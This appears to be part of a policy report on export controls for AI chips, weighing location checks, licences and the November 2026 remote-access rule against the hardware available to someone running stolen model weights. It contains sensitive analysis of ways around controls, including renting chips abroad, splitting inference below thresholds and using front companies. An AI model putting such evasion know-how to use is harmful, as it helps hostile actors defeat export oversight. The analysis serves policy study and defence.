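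The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, but they might also have been in storage or at a site that nobody checked. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

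US officials have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. As of November 11, 2026, prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

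The case became a scandal that month because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an undisclosed relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang accepted that the smuggled computers were going to China but still believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections left the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes.

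### One smuggled server

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys a server with eight H100s and secretly sells it to someone in Shenzhen, who uses it to run a stolen model with 405 billion weights.

If the server never had Fleet Intelligence's tracking program, or the buyer erases it, the chips still work normally because nothing in them depends on it. The only trace of the sale is that Nvidia has never received data from these eight chips. To notice that, Nvidia or the government needs a list of every chip sold and its current owner, which is hard to keep because chips pass through server builders, distributors and data centres. CNAS has proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership, which would supply this list.

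A deadline for the first report would make the list more useful. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the Southeast Asian company "did not have the capacity to store or use" the servers it was buying, so most of them could never have been at the company's own sites to answer a ping from there. If every server had to answer one within 60 days of delivery, the missed deadlines might well have exposed the scheme before anyone rented a warehouse for the replicas.

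Suppose the server reports from Malaysia for six months and then stops reporting. Someone has a reason to ask the company where the server went, and the company's next order may be at risk. But the chips are already working in Shenzhen, and the company's answer will not stop them.

An offline licence would eventually stop the chips even if nobody noticed the sale, unless the Malaysian company was a front for smugglers and kept forwarding new licences to Shenzhen. But no AI chip enforces such a licence today, so the buyer can run the model for as long as the hardware lasts.

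### What silence proves

If a chip stops sending valid replies, it may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, but it may also be broken, switched off to save power, waiting for repair or cut off by a new firewall.

Suppose 100,000 chips normally report, and in a given week 1% of them are silent for innocent reasons. That makes 1,000 silent chips. If smugglers have also taken 200, only one in six of the silent chips is a smuggled one. Four weeks later, honest owners have fixed all but 50 of theirs, while the 200 smuggled chips are still silent. Now four in five are smuggled. (The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them.)

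Waiting therefore makes weak evidence fairly strong, but it also gives the buyer in Shenzhen four weeks, enough time to generate nearly five billion tokens.

Investigators can get an earlier clue from which chips stop responding together. A faulty GPU often fails while the others in its server keep responding. A network failure cuts off a whole site, which later comes back online. It is more suspicious when eight chips in one server stop responding and never come back, although a careful smuggler could remove them during a real outage and blame the outage.

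The owner could also claim that the missing chips are dead. A dead chip can't sign a challenge, so the inspector has to rely on its serial number, which is on a sticker that can be moved to another chip with a hair dryer. Returning dead chips to the manufacturer, which could examine the chips themselves, would be a better test.

Some legitimate sites, including military networks and some laboratories and banks, never report because they deliberately keep their computers off the internet. Staff could bring out signed records on a drive to show that the chips still work, but the records can't establish where the chips are, because that requires timing a reply over a live connection. An inspector would have to visit and challenge the chips on the spot. If regulators exempted offline sites, smugglers could claim to be running one.

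The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens when a chip fails to check in. Flagging 1,000 innocent chips a week would be a nuisance if each led to a phone call, but if the chips shut themselves down, work on all 1,000 would stop, some of it perhaps in hospitals. A grace period of a few weeks would protect most honest owners, but it would also let the buyer in Shenzhen keep using smuggled chips for that long. Offline licences, which need no network connection, suit isolated sites better.

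### Adding controls to chips already sold

A firmware update could probably add a basic location check to the H100 and later chips, and perhaps a licence check too. The H100 prototype needed no new hardware, and Petrie designed the first version of offline licensing for chips already in use.

But the owner has to install the update. Nvidia cannot push firmware onto a machine that is offline or whose owner refuses it, and rollback protection blocks the old version only after the owner has installed the new one. Nvidia had the same problem with the mining limit on cards it had already sold.

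An update would therefore mostly reach honest owners, but it would still help investigators narrow their search for smuggled chips. Suppose a million suitable chips are abroad, and the owners of 900,000 install the update and prove where their chips are. Investigators then have 100,000 left to account for. Many of those will be broken, scrapped or offline, but the smuggled ones will be among them.

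CNAS suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could get foreign owners to cooperate by requiring them to prove periodically that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing more. This could put real pressure on a cloud company that buys thousands of chips a year, including a front company that wants to keep ordering, but it puts none on a person who already has the eight chips they need.

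### Withholding updates and repairs

Nvidia could also stop supporting chips it believes were smuggled. The US government has so far not cut off servicing, even where it has tightened sales. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements for Chinese companies' operations outside China, but its guidance did not cut off servicing or require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

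Losing support would hurt a company that trains models on thousands of smuggled chips, because the company needs new software for new kinds of model and, with that many chips, some are always failing.

Someone who only runs a fixed model needs much less. The model doesn't change, so the driver and firmware that ran it on the first day will still run it a year later. Security fixes matter less on a machine with no network connection. Nvidia could make the chips fail attestation by revoking their certificates, but the chips don't need to pass attestation to run an unencrypted copy of the weights.

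The need for repairs is a more plausible weakness, though it would take effect slowly. The 405-gigabyte model needs at least six H100s, which together have 480 gigabytes of memory. The owner of an eight-chip server could therefore lose two chips and, after rearranging the software, still run the model, but more slowly. If each chip had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing three or more would be about 4% in the first year and 37% over three years. Other parts of the server can fail too, but many of them are ordinary components. A buyer in Shenzhen can also get replacement chips from the people who sold the first ones.

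Withholding repairs might therefore end the use of a stolen model eventually. By then the model would probably be well behind the newest ones.

### Renting a chip that never moves

CNAS mentions an order of servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $400,000 for every eight chips. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, eight of them cost about $12,000 a month, so a thief in a hurry would probably rent chips rather than buy them.

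Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, a practice US export rules generally allowed at the time. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take them home. Malaysia's government was checking the reports. Tim Scott, the committee's chair, complained as he opened the December hearing that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

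Those engineers went to train models. A thief could carry a trained model on a single drive or upload it from home, then rent eight H100s in a properly run data centre near Kuala Lumpur and serve it from there. The chips would pass every ping and audit, and the data centre would renew any licences on time. These controls were all designed to catch an owner who misuses or moves a chip, but in this case the owner has done nothing wrong.

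The company running the data centre might notice something, but it sees mainly an account, a payment and encrypted traffic. If it offers confidential computing, which protects developers' models from dishonest cloud companies, the thief can switch it on to hide the stolen weights from the data centre's staff.

The same problem arises with chips sold lawfully to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. An H200 licensed for use in Shanghai passes a location check there, whatever model it is running.

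Rented chips are easier to cut off than smuggled ones. Once the data centre learns what the thief is doing, it can close the account within minutes, with no special hardware. It also has payment records and login addresses that may help to identify the customer. Investigators usually have no such provider to contact about a smuggled server. But the thief keeps the file and can open an account elsewhere, so closing one account helps only if other providers check their customers too.

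### The remote access rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires more checking of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order. Its main requirements are:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will give "significant" computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
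- If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received the chips, its owner or operator, or whoever transfers the chips, needs a licence.
- Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

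Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

This rule covers inference, unlike the laws with training thresholds. The bureau says it wants to restrict computing power that customers could use for "training or running" advanced models. The rule also applies to some chips that have been abroad for years, because a change of customer can trigger it.

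The thief with eight rented chips is still far below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

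2,000 × 8 = 16,000 units

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

Eight H100s are about 1% of that. Even 750 of them, each running at a tenth of its rated speed, could generate about 470 billion tokens a month from the 405-billion-weight model without exceeding the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance their work over a network. This limit suits training, where thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Inference is easy to divide because each eight-chip server can hold a complete copy of the model and work alone, so a customer could rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the issues companies should raise.

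The rule also depends on who the customer is. Its part on remote access doesn't cover a criminal group from a country without an arms embargo, and a Chinese company might rent chips through a front in Thailand, much as smugglers allegedly bought them through one. Better checks on customers should make fronts harder to maintain, but they will also burden honest businesses. Richard Rudometkin, the server salesman who was willing to promise Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that customers in Malaysia who had already passed screening now face a new layer of compliance.

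None of these requirements covers which model a customer is running. The rule also removes the only export classification that named model weights. The Biden administration created that classification in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and the bureau has now formally rescinded.

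## Running a stolen model on older and Chinese-made chips

A thief in China may not need to smuggle or rent chips. Chinese companies lawfully bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before any of the proposed controls existed. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, also designs its own AI chips, and the US government can't require those to include controls. Whether these chips are enough depends on how many the stolen model needs.

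### Counting the chips

Suppose the model has one trillion weights at one byte each, which take up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640 gigabytes, so the thief needs two servers, which together hold 1,280. The remaining 280 gigabytes serve as working memory, where the chips keep a record of the text each copy of the model has read and written.

A "copy" here means one task in progress, such as a conversation or an attempt to break into a network. One set of weights can serve many copies, because each time a chip fetches a weight from memory, it can use that weight for dozens of tasks.

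Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, report a test in which each Huawei chip ran 96 copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and each copy wrote about 20 tokens per second. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. If the stolen model uses the same share of its weights, each token takes about 1.5 times as much work, so a chip can run about 64 copies:

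1,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 16 chips

100,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 1,560 chips

Sixteen chips are the same two servers that the weights already require. Together, 1,000 copies would write about 52 billion tokens a month.

This estimate is somewhat optimistic. It assumes short tasks of about 4,000 tokens, with 0.28 gigabytes of working memory per copy, which is probably barely enough. It also assumes that two separate servers run as efficiently as Huawei's large cluster. It counts only the chips that generate text. Huawei set aside 96 chips to process prompts alongside 160 that generated text, and the same ratio here would add 60% to the totals.

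The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chips for 1,000 copies | Chips for 100,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case: 20 tokens per second, 4,000-token tasks | 16 | 1,560 |
| 40 tokens per second per copy | 63 | 6,250 |
| 67 tokens per second per copy | 190 | 18,800 |
| 128,000-token tasks | 125–500 | 12,500–50,000 |
| Twice as many weights, same share used per token | 32 | 3,130 |
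| Weights compressed to half a byte each | 10–16 | 780–1,560 |
| Every weight used for every token | 280 | 28,000 |

A chip has to work on fewer tasks at once to finish each one sooner. When Zuo and colleagues tightened the limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, the number of copies per chip fell from 96 to 8.

Long tasks run slowly because the record of each one fills the working memory. *The qs Inequality* (2026) found that a similar DeepSeek model on 64 GPUs generated text less than 1% as fast with 128,000 tokens of context as with 1,000, which is about what one would expect if speed falls in proportion to length. The higher figures in the table apply the same proportion to the starting case, while the lower ones assume that memory size is the only limit. A copy working through a large codebase would be near this row.

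### Huawei's results

CloudMatrix384, the system in Huawei's test, has 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks. Each chip does arithmetic at roughly three quarters of an H100's speed, and Huawei compensates with a fast network between the chips. Bandwidth is less than 3% lower when a chip sends data to a chip in any other server than when it sends data to one in its own.

This suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Huawei spread the experts so widely that each half of a chip held only one expert.

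Zuo and colleagues compare their result with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections. All the systems ran DeepSeek-R1 or its close relative V3 at roughly 50 milliseconds per token.

| System | Copies per chip | Tokens written per second per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei, Ascend 910 | 96 | 1,943 |
| DeepSeek's public service, H800 | Not published | 1,850 |
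| DeepSeek's performance test, H800 | 128 | 2,325 |
| SGLang (open-source software), H100 | 128 | 2,172 |

Huawei's chip came within about 10% of the H100 and 16% of the better H800 result. It was also about 10% slower than the H100 at reading prompts. To fit the chip, the testers rounded the model's weights to eight-bit integers. Its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's own service.

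Most of the testers work for Huawei, which has an interest in the comparison, and the Nvidia figures come from different tests. Even so, the gap is small enough that someone running a stolen model on a CloudMatrix384 would lose little by not having Nvidia chips.

Huawei has since improved on this. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip at the same speed for each user. In that test, 144 chips wrote 345,000 tokens per second, enough for about 17,000 copies of DeepSeek. *FlexNPU* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes software that lets reading and writing share the same chips. On 384 Ascend chips, it raised DeepSeek-R1's output by 5% for one mix of work and 26% for another, compared with a fixed split of the chips between reading and writing.

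Ascend chips are harder to use without help from Huawei's engineers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of about 300 gigabytes, on 16 Ascend chips at a university in Shenzhen. The university's two projects needed twelve patches to Huawei's software before they worked. The chips then crashed so often under load that Yu needed a program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary. Output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and fell at six.

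Some of the bugs corrupted the model's answers without crashing it. A thief would have trouble spotting these errors without a correct version to compare against. But Yu eventually got both projects running correctly, and concluded that the hardware is capable and that most of the cost is engineering.

Training on these chips has gone worse than inference. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Export controls that leave China with Ascend chips may therefore slow training considerably but do much less to stop inference.

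A stolen model would need some porting. SemiAnalysis notes that Huawei was able to document support for DeepSeek V4 from the model's first day. But nobody will have prepared Huawei's software for an American company's secret design. A thief who took only the weights would also have to reconstruct the program that runs them.

### Older chips and ordinary computers

The A100, A800 and H20 are the main older Nvidia chips in China. The A800 is an A100 with slower networking, and the H20 is a weaker variant of the H100. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes using H20s, which it says remain widely deployed, to serve a model with 1.6 trillion weights, more than the model in the example has.

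The A800 has no circuits for the eight-bit number format that many recent models use. *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that an existing version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran out of memory on the A800 because it converted whole tables of numbers at once. An AI agent found the cause in the error logs and rewrote the operation to convert them in small pieces. The repaired version generated tokens faster in 42 of 45 tests. If AI agents can do this work, the engineering that took Yu so much effort may not be a barrier for long.

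*DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running that model on four AMD MI250 accelerators, a design from 2021. Together they generated 1,327 tokens per second for 64 users. The model is fairly small, with 284 billion weights, of which it uses about 13 billion per token.

Some setups barely use AI chips. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) ran Kimi-K2, which has one trillion weights, at one byte per weight on a local machine that splits the work between its CPU and GPU. The model generated 22 tokens per second for a single user, or about 58 million a month. That is slow for a business but enough for someone planning one attack.

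Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Cascadia*, linked eleven personal computers with ordinary network cables. Each had 64 gigabytes of memory and an Intel processor with built-in graphics. Together, the computers ran Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, stored at about half a byte per weight. With 88 tasks in progress, they generated 60 tokens per second in total, or less than one per task. A task running alone typically got between 4 and 15 tokens per second.

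To match the two servers in the starting case, a thief would need about 330 of these groups, or 3,600 computers. Running 1,000 copies this way would be clumsy, but a thief could feasibly run a few. The Chip Security Act wouldn't apply to any of the computers.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tallies the chips that Chinese companies have bought, made, smuggled or rented. It counts them in H100-equivalents, based on how much arithmetic each chip can do.

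| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100, A800 and H800 | 435,000 | 217,000 | |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 | |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 | |
| **All lawful imports** | **2 million** | **460,000** | **395,000–570,000** |
| Chinese-made | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled | | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
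| **Total** | | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

About 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are in China itself. Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, and companies such as Alibaba and Cambricon made the rest.

In a second article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors didn't share their numbers beforehand, but Corvino admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks could be a third of China's total.

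Counting in H100-equivalents understates what this stock can do with a stolen model. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 because it does arithmetic much more slowly. But generating tokens depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20's memory is fast. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the stock inside China would be about 3.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.8 million.

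The same is true of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that it does arithmetic half as fast as an H100, but its memory is about as fast as the H100's. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's much more powerful B300. At those prices, the 950DT and the B300 offer the same memory speed per dollar. One server with eight of the 144-gigabyte version could hold the trillion-weight model, and the chips would cost about $160,000. But Epoch AI expects the units shipping in 2026 to have only 96 gigabytes, in which case the thief would need more than eight.

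Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's production will be equivalent to 23 million. The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits next to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign supplies before the US restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028, when that share would still be equivalent to about a million H100s a year.

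### Lawful sales of the H200

ChinaTalk's count leaves out the H200, which the US has licensed for export to China since January 2026. It is the most powerful chip Nvidia has legally exported to China, but sales have been surprisingly slow.

US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had arrived in China, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

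By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

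These figures don't fit together well. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, which is far too low. Perhaps Nvidia sold most of the chips in other quarters, or the Hong Kong figure is too high. If that figure is right and Beijing lets the chips in, they would add a third to the computing power inside China.

Beijing is reluctant because it wants to build up its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%. In Washington, the package of bills attached to the defence bill would ban sales of the more powerful Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Faisal, but the H200 is a generation older.

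### Whether this stock defeats chip controls

A sceptic could argue that controls on new chips come too late, because China already has enough chips to run a stolen model. In the starting case, 100,000 copies of the model need 1,560 chips, about 0.1% of the H20s in China, and 1,000 copies need two servers. The existing chips work without a licence or a location check, and their owners have no reason to install firmware that would require either.

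For small operations this argument seems right. No plausible control on future chips would keep a Chinese government agency from finding 16 old ones.

Defenders of controls can reply that the stock still limits how much anyone can do with the model. Suppose a government wants 100,000 copies to do AI research or write software, each producing 67 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of context. Combining those two rows of the table gives somewhere between 150,000 and 600,000 chips, or between 8% and a third of the H100-equivalents inside China. (The calculation is crude, because speed and length affect each other.)

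Those chips are also already in use. If Corvino is right that China's AI companies need about as much computing power as they have, a large operation would have to take chips away from other work, which a government could order but a criminal group couldn't.

Cost matters less. At the rental price of $2 an hour used earlier, 1,560 chips would cost about $2.3 million a month, which a state or a large company could afford but most hobbyists could not.

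ChinaTalk's tally doesn't account for chips wearing out. If 10% of the H20s fail each year, about 520,000 of the original 1.5 million will still work after ten years, or about 900,000 if 5% fail each year. Either number is hundreds of times what is needed to run 100,000 copies in the starting case.

Companies often replace chips before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. This reduces the number of older chips in large data centres, but the retired chips may move to the second-hand market, where someone who has stolen a model could buy them.

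Chip failures don't shrink China's total AI computing power either, as long as production continues. If 10% of its chips failed each year, China would lose about 180,000 H100-equivalents annually, and Huawei alone is expected to make nearly five times that many in 2026.

### How long new chips would take to dominate

Outside China, old chips lose their importance faster, because the industry is growing so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in the year after every new chip began to carry a control, the older chips would make up only a third of the total by the end of that year. In general, if the stock multiplies by *g* each year, the share that carries the control after *t* years is:

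share covered = 1 − 1/*g*ᵗ

| Growth of the world's stock | Half covered after | 90% covered after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triples each year | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| Doubles each year | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Grows by half each year | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

Retiring old chips would shorten these times slightly. CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for engineering. With that added, the control would cover half the world's AI computing power in roughly two to six years, or between early 2029 and late 2032 if work began now. Covering 90% would take about three and a half to ten years.

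Ansari cites an estimate that new chips will take four years to spread, which looks too long if growth continues near its 2025 rate. But spending on data centres could fall, and the old chips would then matter for longer.

The calculation assumes that every maker takes part. Without Huawei, coverage of new production would stop at about 96% at 2026 levels, and the uncovered chips would be concentrated in China, where coverage might never reach half. New Huawei chips would carry no American control, and Nvidia has stopped shipping China the chips that could. If all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had the control and entered China now, they would make up about a quarter of the computing power there. The uncontrolled chips would still be running, and China would have more computing power than before.

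Covering Chinese chips would take an agreement with China. Scher and Thiergart say that remote location checks would need newly made chips or a second processor installed beside each existing one. Until those were ready, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, starting almost immediately if China let them in. But these inspections would show only that declared chips had stayed in place, and a government that had stolen a model could leave its two servers off the declaration.
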